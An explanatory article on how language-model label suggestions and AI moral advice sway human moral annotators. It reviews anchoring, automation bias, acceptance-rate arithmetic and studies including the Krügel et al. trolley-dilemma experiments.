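# How model-suggested labels influence human moral annotators

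## Moral labels, model suggestions and the problem of independence

Moral annotation means assigning a moral verdict, value or category to an action, situation or text. Researchers use the labels to train and score language models, and to study what people consider wrong. In many projects, a language model now labels each item first, and a person then accepts, rejects or edits the label. Datasets made with this procedure, called a hybrid pipeline, are often described as "human-verified". The value of that description depends on how the person would have labeled the item without seeing the model's label.

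*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,000 anecdotes posted on Reddit, along with readers' verdicts. In one, a salesperson in an insurance company's uniform knocked on a householder's door. The householder, who already had insurance, said "Sorry, not interested" before the salesperson could speak, and closed the door. A friend thought this was rude.

Suppose a project asks annotators whether the householder's action was "wrong" or "not wrong". One annotator sees only the story and the two options, and so gives a blind label. Another also sees the line "Suggested: wrong", and so gives an assisted label. If both tick "wrong", their entries look the same in the finished dataset.

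### What annotators produce

The simplest moral label is a verdict. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that includes judgments on whether a narrator clearly should not have done something and whether an excuse is reasonable. Other projects also ask annotators for reasons. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each of 500 items from ETHICS. On everyday cases, annotators who judged an action wrong also chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises.

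Annotators who agree on a moral label often have different reasons for it. Their final labels agreed at a rate of 0.881 across the whole set, but on the everyday cases the principles they chose overlapped by only 0.420. Overlap here is the number of principles two annotators shared divided by the number that either of them chose. When a suggested label comes with a short rationale, a person who clicks "accept" may therefore agree with the label for reasons quite different from those in the rationale.

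Projects collect several labels per item because one person's verdict may be a slip or a minority view. With several verdicts, they can also estimate how opinion divides. Lourie and colleagues treat the share of votes for a verdict as an estimate of the probability that a member of the community holds it. All seven votes they counted on the salesperson story blamed the salesperson, so the estimated share who would blame the householder is zero. This estimate is rough, because even if three in ten members would have blamed the householder, there would be a chance of about 8% that none of the seven votes did.

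That arithmetic assumes the voters judged separately. To make the votes more independent, Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post. A voter could still have read earlier verdicts before writing their own, so the problem of independence predates language models.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead used repeated labelling to remove disputed items. They had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement. They kept long stories from Reddit only if at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% of them agreed. The main dataset therefore consists of clear-cut cases, with about 1,000 contentious ones in a separate set. A correct suggestion can change far more answers on contested cases than on clear-cut ones, where nearly everyone would give that answer anyway.

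Most projects then reduce the labels for each item to a majority label, the one that more than half of the annotators chose. With five annotators, a 3–2 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. If 60% of possible annotators would call an action wrong, a new panel of five blind annotators will have a majority for "wrong" about 68% of the time and for "not wrong" the rest of the time. Machidon and colleagues therefore use the majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth.

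Annotators can also agree by luck. Two people who each tick "wrong" on nine items in ten, at random and without reading, will agree on 82% of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. For two annotators the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators who tick labels at random score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and rating scales. Machidon and colleagues' agreement of 0.881 corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly half the labels.

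Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model annotations of 99 reasoning traces, the text a model writes on its way to an answer. Agreement was 87% on whether a trace had settled on a verdict early, with a kappa of 0.71. Agreement was higher, at 89%, on whether the trace contained any checking of that verdict, but kappa was only 0.65. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 55% on the first question and 69% on the second.

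Kappa and alpha correct only for chance agreement. If every annotator copies the same suggestions, and those suggestions aren't all the same label, kappa equals 1 even though no one has judged any of the items. A later section covers how shared suggestions affect agreement and majority votes in practice.

### Anchoring, automation bias and good reasons

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value or answer that the person has already seen. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate.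 The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the initial value, move away from it, and stop too soon. People can also produce the initial value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

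These tasks all require a numerical answer. A choice between "wrong" and "not wrong" gives people no scale to adjust along, so the explanation does not apply to moral verdicts without modification. Annotation researchers use "anchoring" more loosely. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, describe it as a bias towards the first option a person meets, especially a plausible one. In their experiment, which resembles the salesperson example, a control group labelled the topics of conversation excerpts unaided, while other annotators saw the line "Suggested tags:" and a model's list below the excerpt.

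*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how a suggestion changes the order in which annotators consider labels. An annotator who has a suggestion first decides whether that label is correct, and considers the alternatives only if it is not. When two labels are both defensible, the annotator may then accept the suggested one without weighing the other. Neither study asked for moral verdicts, but a contested moral item also has two defensible labels.

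Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its quality warrants. An annotator lets the suggested label stand because it comes from a system they think is usually right, or at least better informed than they are. Some reliance is sensible when the answer can be checked and the system has a good record. A contested moral item may have no agreed answer to score the system against, which makes it hard to say how much reliance is too much.

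An annotator can also change her mind for a good reason. Suppose the rationale below "Suggested: wrong" is that the visitor was only doing his job and never got to speak. She had not thought of that, finds it convincing, and could defend her new verdict to the friend and to the householder. Her label is still her own judgment, even though it is an assisted label and may differ from the one she would have given blind.

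Changing what annotators are shown would, in principle, distinguish anchoring, automation bias and persuasion. Anchoring should persist even when annotators know that a coin toss picked the suggested label. Automation bias should weaken when they believe the label came from an unreliable program. Persuasion depends on the content of the rationale, so it should persist when the rationale is attributed to a different author. Ordinary annotation projects don't vary any of these things, and the recorded label is the same whichever process produced it.

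### Why acceptance cannot establish agreement

A small model makes the difficulty exact. It is an illustration and makes no claim about how people think. Let p be the probability that an annotator would blindly judge a given action "wrong". Now show the annotator "Suggested: wrong". With probability a she adopts the suggestion, whatever her own view would have been. Otherwise she gives her blind judgment. The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that annotators leave unchanged or mark as correct, is then

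acceptance rate = a + (1 − a)p

The first term covers the annotators who adopt the suggestion. The second covers those who judge for themselves and arrive at the same answer.

Suppose a project reports that its annotators accepted 90% of suggestions. If p = 0.9 and a = 0, the formula gives 0 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, it gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In the p = 0.9 case the suggestions had no influence at all. In the p = 0.5 case the annotators, left alone, would have split down the middle. Other pairs fit equally well:

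| Blind probability of "wrong" (p) | Probability of adopting the suggestion (a) | Acceptance rate | Verdicts changed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 90% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 90% | 40 |

For any p up to 0.9, setting a = (0.9 − p)/(1 − p) reproduces the 90% exactly. Because one observed number cannot determine two unknowns, a larger sample would estimate the 90% more precisely but would not help to choose between the rows.

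Rejections give some information about a and p. In the model, an annotator rejects the suggestion only if she judges for herself and disagrees, so the rejection rate is (1 − a)(1 − p). If 10% of suggestions are rejected, a is therefore at most 0.9. So is p, provided that nobody rejects suggestions just to be contrary.

Beck and colleagues gave two groups of students suggested labels for German tweets about Covid-19 measures, in two rounds. One group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and the other accepted 68% and then 69%. Beck and colleagues conclude from the stable rates that the students remained critical. The rejections show that the students were not simply clicking through, and if the tweets in both rounds were equally hard, the stable rates count against growing trust in the system. But they don't count against a constant influence, because an acceptance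 rate of 73% fits both a = 0 with p = 0.73 and a = 0.46 with p = 0.5.

A blind match rate is better evidence, even when the percentage is the same. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three annotators sorted 229 acts into moral categories without seeing the benchmark's labels or any model's output. The benchmark's labels matched the annotators' majority on 198 acts, or 86.5%. This rate compares each label with a majority of three rather than a single person, so it is not quite an estimate of p. But suggestions could not have produced the match, because the annotators saw none. Some designs fall in between, such as *MM-SCALE* (2026), which has annotators rate an action first and asks them to reconfirm when a model's prediction differs by a point or more.

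To separate p from a, a project needs a second observation. It can measure p directly by having some annotators answer without seeing a suggestion. Alternatively, it can show some annotators the opposite suggestion, "not wrong". In the model, these annotators answer "wrong" with probability (1 − a)p, and subtracting this from the acceptance rate leaves a. This difference between annotators who saw a label and those who saw its opposite is the suggestion effect. If p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the two groups would answer "wrong" 90% and 10% of the time. If a were 0, both would do so 50% of the time.

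### Where the model is too simple

A single value of a combines the effects of anchoring, automation bias and persuasion, and a may differ between items. Suppose half the items in a dataset are so clear that everyone would agree with the suggestion without seeing it, while on the other half p = 0.5 and a = 0.6. Annotators then accept every suggestion on the clear items and 80% on the contested ones, or 90% overall. The suggestions changed 30 of every 100 verdicts on the contested items and none on the clear ones, but the overall rate doesn't show this.

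A combined acceptance rate can also hide differences between annotators. If one annotator accepts every suggestion and another ignores the suggestions but happens to agree with 80% of them, their combined rate is again 90%. In Beck and colleagues' study, one student accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second per tweet on average, while all the others took at least seven seconds. The researchers removed that student's labels, but the number of accepted suggestions still varied substantially among the remaining students.

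Finally, a may depend on which label the model suggests. An annotator might readily accept "not wrong" but want reasons before accepting "wrong", or the reverse. We then need a separate adoption probability for each suggestion. The suggestion "wrong" can only change the answers of people who would otherwise have answered "not wrong", a share of 1 − p, and the suggestion "not wrong" can only change the answers of the remaining share, p. The measured suggestion effect is then an average of the two adoption probabilities, weighted by those shares. On an evenly divided item, an effect of 0.5 could mean that annotators adopt either suggestion half the time, or that they adopt "wrong" 20% of the time and "not wrong" 80% of the time.

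## How moral datasets combine model proposals with human review

In the salesperson example, the model supplied a single verdict, but in real projects a language model may write the scenario, the label, the reasons for the label, or all three. A person may then check every item or only a few dozen out of thousands.

Calling an item "human-verified" doesn't specify what a person confirmed, because a single item can contain several things to check. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents MoralChoice, a survey for language models with 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. Each item has a story, two possible actions, a classification as ambiguous or not, and labels for the rules an action violates, such as "do not kill". In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life.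 A reviewer could find the story realistic but not ambiguous, or agree about the rule and still disagree about what the child should do.

Projects also differ in what they ask of the reviewer. Applied to the salesperson story, the main procedures would look like this:

| Procedure | What the person sees and does | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | Reads the story and the label "wrong", then marks the label correct or incorrect | The person did not object to the label |
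| Editing | Reads the story, the label and a draft rationale, then changes whatever seems mistaken | The person found the final version acceptable, though most of it may be the model's |
| Judging a model-written scenario | Reads a story that a model wrote, with no suggested verdict, and gives a verdict | The verdict is the person's own, but the model chose the story |
| Spot check | Does any of the above for a small sample | An estimated rate for the whole dataset, most of which no one has reviewed |

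### A yes/no check with corrections

Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, combined a yes/no check with editing to label the moral content of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. Their labels come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six pairs: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation and liberty/oppression. A morality frame adds roles to the foundation. An actor does something, a target is affected by it, and each role is either positive or negative.

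One tweet complained that Fox News hosts followed strict Covid protocols while telling viewers that masks and vaccines were "liberal plots". The model labelled the tweet fairness/cheating, with the hosts as the negative actor and the viewers as the negative target. Its explanation was that the hosts were being hypocritical.

Islam and Goldwasser got such labels by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o definitions of the foundations and roles, followed by seven worked examples with explanations. The examples covered all six foundations and included a tweet with no moral content. For each new tweet, GPT-4o returned a foundation, a set of roles and an explanation of each.

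Nine unpaid volunteers from the researchers' academic networks then reviewed the output for 150 tweets. Five worked in natural language processing or computational social science. Before starting, the volunteers studied eight examples with explanations and received corrections on two practice items.

Annotators saw each tweet with GPT-4o's foundation, roles and explanations, and marked whether the foundation and roles were correct. Ticking "yes" finished the item, while ticking "no" meant they had to choose a foundation from a list and highlight the actors and targets in the text. Disagreeing therefore took more work than agreeing, which gave an annotator with a mild doubt a reason to tick "yes".

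The annotators seem to have read the material. Their average time for a batch of 50 tweets ranged from 30 to 90 minutes, or 36 to 108 seconds per tweet.

Islam and Goldwasser counted GPT-4o's answer as correct when a majority of annotators ticked "yes". When a majority ticked "no", the correct answer was the annotators' own majority label. By this measure, GPT-4o was 90.79% accurate on the whole frame and 92.67% accurate on the foundation alone. The second figure is higher because annotators sometimes rejected a frame because of its roles but kept its foundation.

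The 90.79% is therefore an acceptance rate, with the limits described in the previous section. Everyone who judged GPT-4o's answers had those answers on the screen, and no group labelled the tweets without them. Some comparison with unassisted labels may have been possible, because the tweets came from an earlier study that, according to Islam and Goldwasser, had trained its own morality-frame classifier on human-annotated data. For the labelling task, Islam and Goldwasser used only the text of the tweets.

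The review exposed some mistakes. One tweet reported that the Pentagon would require Covid vaccines for all troops by September 15. GPT-4o labelled it authority/subversion, with the explanation that the Pentagon was using its authority to protect the troops' health. The tweet doesn't mention health or safety protocols, and Islam and Goldwasser regard it as a plain statement of fact. They found that GPT-4o did worse on tweets without moral content than on moral ones.

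An annotator can catch that kind of error by comparing the explanation with the tweet. It is harder to notice that a plausible label is not the one she would have chosen. The Fox News tweet could also be about care/harm, because the hosts were putting their viewers at risk. Islam and Goldwasser acknowledge that a tweet can express several foundations, but their procedure records only one. A "yes" on the Fox News tweet shows that the annotator found fairness/cheating defensible, but she might have picked care/harm from a list with no suggested label.

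### How much disagreement an alpha of 0.979 leaves

Islam and Goldwasser describe their Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979 as satisfactory, but it means the annotators hardly ever disagreed. They do not specify whether the figure refers to the yes/no answers or the final labels, so both are worth calculating.

Suppose three annotators labeled each of the 150 tweets, giving 450 pairs of answers, and 91% of the answers were "yes". Two random answers would then differ about 16% of the time (2 × 0.91 × 0.09). An alpha of 0.979 means the annotators disagreed only 2.1% as often as that, or on between one and two of the 450 pairs. A tweet with a two-to-one split produces two such pairs, so the annotators would have split on about one of the 150 tweets.

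If alpha instead refers to the final labels, and these are spread evenly over six foundations and "none", random answers would differ 86% of the time and the same alpha would allow about four split tweets. The number of annotators per tweet is also uncertain. Islam and Goldwasser write that each annotator completed three batches of 50, which implies nine per tweet, but their example of a disagreement involves three people. With nine annotators, between two and twelve tweets would have had a single dissenter.

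Three annotators disagreed about a tweet that compared the "gene jab" to petrol poured on flames and called people turkeys looking forward to Christmas. GPT-4o labelled it sanctity/degradation. One annotator agreed, another chose care/harm, and the third saw no moral foundation in it. The researchers resolved such cases through discussion, but they do not state whether they calculated alpha before or after those discussions.

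Machidon and colleagues' annotators, who chose moral principles from a list, agreed much less than Islam and Goldwasser's. But that study allowed several principles per item and measured agreement differently, so the gap is not an estimate of GPT-4o's influence. Similar training, easy tweets and the discussions could all have raised agreement among Islam and Goldwasser's annotators. These annotators also all read the same proposed answer and the same argument for it before deciding. Without labels made before seeing the proposal, we can't tell how much that contributed.

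### The comparison without explanations

Islam and Goldwasser also report that, without explanations, overall accuracy fell from 90.79% to 64.81% and accuracy on the foundation fell from 92.67% to 71.7%. These results could be strong evidence that explanations influence reviewers, but the paper's account of what changed can be read in two ways.

Islam and Goldwasser write in the text that annotators judged the morality frames without looking at the explanations. On this reading, GPT-4o's labels stayed the same and only what annotators saw on the screen changed. A majority would then have accepted, with the explanation visible, about three-quarters of the frames that a majority rejected when they saw the label alone ((90.79 − 64.81) / (100 − 64.81) = 0.74).

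Even the 64.81% would not be a blind match rate, because annotators still saw the label. If seeing a label never makes people less likely to choose it, the blind rate is the same or lower. On this reading, the headline figure is at least 26 percentage points above the blind rate.

The results table points to the other reading, because it lists the two conditions as methods, "few-shot" with and without explanations, and "few-shot" describes how a model is prompted. If the researchers also removed the explanations from GPT-4o's worked examples, the model may have produced worse labels. Annotators would then have been right to reject more of them, and an unknown part of the 26 points would be due to label quality.

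Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tweets out of 150. The reported 90.79% falls between 136 correct answers (90.67%) and 137 (91.33%), and 64.81% falls between 97 and 98. Islam and Goldwasser must have used a different total or some form of averaging that they do not describe, and the two conditions may not cover the same tweets. The drop is therefore suggestive, but it can't be used to measure how explanations affect reviewers.

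The annotators thought the explanations helped. Five of the nine called the task "very hard" without labels and explanations, and eight called it "easy" with them. They also reported that explanations cut their working time by at least half. These are self-reports from volunteers who, as Islam and Goldwasser note, may have been well disposed towards the task. An explanation can make the task easier by teaching annotators what "sanctity/degradation" means or by leaving them less to decide. A later section discusses this difference.

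### Checking a small sample

Islam and Goldwasser's annotators saw every label in the evaluation, but larger datasets usually rely on human review of a sample. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 3,302 stories in which a moral conflict escalates over five steps. In one, a person who is short of money finds a wallet full of cash, and by the fifth step a police officer is demanding it. Each step has two possible actions, for a total of 33,020.

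Wu and colleagues used two schemes to label the value behind each action: the six moral foundations, and Schwartz's theory of basic values, which has ten categories such as security and benevolence. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus) labelled the actions separately, and Wu and colleagues kept the label that at least two of them gave. People decided the around forty cases in which all three models gave different labels.

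Wu and colleagues print the three models' labels for one complete story. The models agreed on six of its ten actions. The final label matched GPT-4o-mini's on all ten, including one action that the other two models had both labeled care/harm. A manual correction might explain this exception to the majority rule. On two actions, all three models chose different labels, which is surprising if that happened only about forty times in the whole dataset.

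Twelve graduate students reviewed 120 dilemmas, half with moral foundations labels and half with Schwartz labels. Three students reviewed each dilemma. A screenshot in the appendix confirms that they saw the model's label. In one case, a village doctor must decide what to do about a contagious patient who refuses to quarantine. Below the action "Forcibly isolate the patient to protect the community", the student could mark the behaviour as aligning or not aligning with care/harm. The students agreed with 80.3% of the moral foundations labels and 83.5% of the Schwartz labels.

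Students were instructed to judge whether the label was the most appropriate of the six values, but the answer options mentioned only whether the behaviour "aligns" with it. Forced isolation protects the community from harm, but it is also an exercise of authority, so a student might well have accepted authority/subversion too if that had been the suggested label. The 80.3% figure is therefore better evidence that the labels are defensible than that people would have chosen them from the six.

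If the students' rejection rate holds across the dataset, a typical student would reject about 6,500 of the 33,020 moral foundations labels. Nobody knows which ones, because the students reviewed so few. They saw 120 labels per scheme (0.4% of the total) if "dilemma" means a single step, or 600 (1.8%) if it means a whole five-step story.

A spot check may also cover something other than the moral label. GPT-4o wrote more than 2,500 dilemmas for *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025), each with six possible actions, one for each foundation. In one dilemma, a manager at a software company discovers a security flaw that could expose users' data. The care option is to warn the users immediately, and the loyalty option is to work on the flaw with the team first.

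GPT-4o then graded its own dilemmas on 20 questions about the labels, such as whether the loyalty option precisely represents loyalty, and about style and realism, such as whether the text uses the first person. The researchers kept 1,079 dilemmas with high grades and a good balance of foundations. One author graded 10% of the dilemmas by hand, and GPT-4o's grades agreed with the author's in over 92% of cases.

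The 92% figure measures agreement about whether the dilemmas follow the rules for writing them, not about what the manager should do. The dataset doesn't need to settle the second question, because its purpose is to find out which foundations models favour. Jotautaitė and colleagues do not state whether the author saw GPT-4o's grades before giving their own, or how often items passed. Without the pass rate, the 92% is hard to interpret. If the author and the model each passed 95% of items at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time.

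For *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 1,360 everyday dilemmas and listed the people affected and the values at stake for each action. In one dilemma, a guest must decide whether to eat a dish he dislikes after a friend has gone to great trouble to cook it. GPT-4's labels include "honesty" for the guest who declines, "care" for the friend who cooked, and "observance" for the other guests, who witness the scene.

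To find out whether the dilemmas resemble real ones, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. Software found the three most similar dilemmas in the dataset for each post, and the researchers judged whether they were in fact similar. They report a precision of 81.8%, a recall of 90.0% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.526. These values may reflect agreement between two raters rather than accuracy against a correct answer. Two raters could produce exactly these values if they agreed on 24 of the 30 posts, including 18 that both judged to have at least one similar dilemma.

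Chiu and colleagues checked the values themselves less thoroughly. They chose five posts with closely matching dilemmas and searched the readers' comments for words related to the values GPT-4 had listed. On average, they found 60% of the values. This suggests that GPT-4 often names concerns that people raise, at least when the post and dilemma match closely. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to accept or reject individual labels, such as "observance" in the dinner-table dilemma. They use these labels to infer which values a language model prefers from the actions it chooses, so a wrong label would affect that result.

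### Human verdicts on scenarios written by a model

A project can use a model to write scenarios and leave the moral judgments to people. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* for NormLens, a dataset of images paired with actions. They used a model because, in early tests, people had trouble inventing varied and interesting situations.

ChatGPT received a description of an image and proposed an action that would be fine in that setting, along with a different context in which the same action would be wrong. For example, reading a book is fine on a sofa but wrong while driving. ChatGPT then filtered out actions it considered impossible or acceptable in the new context, so it had in effect judged every remaining action to be wrong there. Finally, software searched a large collection of image descriptions for one similar to the new context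 and retrieved its image.

Five people then judged each of about 2,200 situations. Han and colleagues describe showing them the image, the action and three options (wrong, okay or impossible), but do not mention showing a suggested verdict. The annotators also wrote their own reasons.

The human annotators' answers differed sharply from the model's. All the judgments in the final dataset agreed on 934 situations, of which only 187 were judged "wrong", 350 "okay" and 397 "impossible". Across the whole dataset, Han and colleagues report that people judged more than 70% of situations okay or impossible. They conclude that machine-generated judgments often fail to match human ones, and that a good benchmark of this kind needs human annotation.

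Some of this gap may come from the images. The model judged a written context, while the annotators saw a picture that software had matched to that context. If the context was "driving a car" and the picture showed a parked car, reading a book would be fine. Even so, the result shows why open questions are useful. If the annotators had seen "Suggested: wrong" and a yes/no question, they would have had a default answer for each situation and might not have thought of "impossible".

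Han and colleagues also had the human verdicts reviewed. A second worker read each verdict with its explanation and marked it "I agree" or "I do not agree", and they kept only the verdicts marked "I agree". They meant this step to remove explanations that made no sense, such as a claim that reading is always great. But a worker could also mark "I do not agree" because she held a different moral view, which would remove a sincere minority verdict.

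The dataset retains an average of about 4.6 out of five judgments for unanimous situations and 4.5 for those with two different answers, so the filter removed roughly 8% to 10% of judgments in these groups. Some situations may be unanimous only because the filter removed the only dissenting judgment. Like Islam and Goldwasser's annotators, the reviewing worker saw an existing answer and the reasons for it before deciding, but here the answer came from a person rather than a model.

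Verdicts collected this way are still much closer to blind labels than accepted suggestions are. The model mainly influences which situations people judge. ChatGPT generated so many situations in settings such as funerals and hospitals that Han and colleagues had to limit the number containing those words. A dataset can accurately record human opinion on each item and still cover only the kinds of wrongdoing that a model tends to produce.

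### Blank forms and visible labels in one study

Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used both a blank form and visible labels in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. Language models reasoned about moral questions in four steps. For each step, a scoring model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. A step about consequences, for instance, would earn points for utilitarianism. Three annotators with some training in moral philosophy reviewed 30 items for each of three tasks.

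In the first task, the annotators saw a reasoning step and an empty table, and divided the 100 points themselves. Huang and colleagues compared the annotators' points with the scoring model's using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of points have the same proportions and 0 when they have no theory in common. The average similarity was 0.859. Because the table was empty, the annotators could not have copied the model's answer.

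However, giving annotators a blank form doesn't guarantee a demanding test. In one published example, the scoring model gave the five theories 35, 20, 25, 10 and 10 points. An annotator who ignored the text and gave each theory 20 points would have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the model's answer, higher than the annotators' average. Cosine similarity is high whenever the annotator and the model both spread their points widely, so it should be compared with chance, just as raw agreement should.

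For the second task, the form displayed the scoring model's labels. Annotators read, for example, that one step relied mainly on virtue ethics and the next on utilitarianism, and had to mark the shift as justified or not. They marked it as justified in 85 of 90 judgments (94.4%). The question depended on both labels being correct, so an annotator who thought that neither step involved virtue ethics had no direct way to record this.

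The 94.4% is the share of shifts that people called justified. It doesn't measure how often they agreed with the scoring model, though Huang and colleagues present it as support for their automated annotations. The scoring model had also judged whether thousands of shifts were justified, and its average score was only 0.185 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all of that average came from reasoning traces without a shift, which automatically score 1 by the paper's definition and made up 16.4% to 17.8% of the total. The scoring model must therefore have scored the actual shifts close to 0 on average, while people called nearly all of them justified.

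In the third task, annotators rated overall coherence from 0 to 100, and the information they were shown seems to have had little effect. The form displayed a category for each reasoning trace, derived from the scoring model's labels, and instructed annotators to give lower ratings to traces with more shifts between theories. Only 23 of the 90 ratings fell in the prescribed range. The average was about 81 in all three categories, and 35 of the ratings were exactly 80.

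Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may not notice such shifts, or that the form was not sensitive enough to detect their reactions. Either way, the annotators did not simply follow the category they saw. It appeared only as a heading above each item, and nobody asked them whether it was correct.

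## Experiments on AI advice and moral judgment

In experiments on moral advice, researchers randomly assign people opposite recommendations about the same case and compare their verdicts to measure the suggestion effect, a. None of the projects in the previous section varied the suggestion in this way.

### Contradictory advice about a runaway trolley

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used advice generated by ChatGPT. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

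A week later, they showed these answers to people who judged one of two trolley dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and told others that the same text came from a "moral advisor".

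Advice from either source changed participants' verdicts in both dilemmas. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that in the bridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 25% when ChatGPT advised against it, so a = 0.38. With the moral advisor, 72% and 17% approved, so a = 0.55. For both sources, the majority verdict changed with the advice. The difference in effect between the sources narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and there was no sign of a difference in the switch dilemma.

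When the researchers asked participants whether they would have reached the same verdict without the advice, 80% said yes. That figure alone doesn't show that participants underestimated the advice's influence. If a is 0.38 and equal numbers of people receive each recommendation, the advice changes 19% of verdicts (half of a), close to the 20% who said it had changed theirs.

The better evidence comes from the verdicts that participants said they would have given without advice. These verdicts still leaned towards the advice participants had read, which would not happen if people could subtract its influence. In three of four comparisons, the effect was no smaller than for the actual verdicts. This is possible only if many of those who said their verdict would have been different had rejected the advice. A project therefore can't measure the influence of its suggestions by asking annotators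 whether the suggestions swayed them.

Participants were readier to suspect other people. Only 67% thought that the others would have given the same verdict without advice.

### Advice without reasons

In a follow-up experiment in May 2023, Krügel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's arguments caused the effect. They used only the bridge dilemma and two of the original answers, each with a clear one-sentence recommendation and several sentences of argument. Some participants saw the full answer and others saw it without the argument. The researchers also varied the direction of the advice and its stated source, which made eight groups (2 × 2 × 2). The analysis included 1,269 participants.

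The table gives *a* for each pair of groups in both experiments. The last column gives *p*, the blind approval rate that the simple model of adoption implies. It equals the approval rate after advice not to push, divided by 1 − *a*.

| Experiment and source of advice | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push | a | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT, with reasons | 63% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
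| 2022, moral advisor, with reasons | 72% | 17% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 2023, ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2023, ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 2023, moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 2023, moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Reasons did not make the advice more influential. For ChatGPT, *a* was 0.11 higher without reasons (95% interval roughly −0.02 to 0.25, with about 160 people per group), so any benefit from including them was at most very small. For the moral advisor, the difference was only 0.02 (95% interval about ±0.13 around that value), so a modest benefit is still possible.

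Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they didn't follow it more often. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its plausibility 3.95 on average with an argument and 3.29 without one.

Islam and Goldwasser's annotators, by contrast, accepted fewer labels when no explanation was given, though those labels may also have been worse. The tasks also differ, because the names of moral foundations need some explaining and "push the stranger" does not.

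### The missing no-advice group and the excluded participants

Neither experiment included people who judged the dilemma without advice. This doesn't affect the value of a, but it makes it impossible to tell which recommendation changed people's judgments. If people adopt either recommendation equally readily, the implied values of p mean that 38% to 50% would approve of pushing the stranger if they received no advice. Krügel and colleagues note that most people reject the push, so the true share may well be lower.

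If the unaided approval rate is lower, the advice to push had more influence than the advice not to. With ChatGPT's reasoned advice, 70% approved of pushing when advised to push and 27% when advised not to. If 35% would have approved unaided, the advice to push changed the verdict of 54% of those who would have rejected pushing ((0.70 − 0.35) / 0.65), while the advice not to push changed the verdict of only 23% of those who would have approved ((0.35 − 0.27) / 0.35). If 27% would have approved unaided, the advice not to push changed nothing, and the whole effect came from the advice to push, which contradicted the usual verdict.

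The exclusions also affect how far the results apply. In the first experiment, Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 (41%) who could afterwards identify both the source and the direction of the advice. If the other 59% ignored the advice, the effect of ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma was about 0.16 across all participants, compared with 0.38 among those analysed.

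This smaller number applies to casual readers of AI advice. The larger one may be a better estimate for annotators, because they can hardly overlook a label they have to accept or reject.

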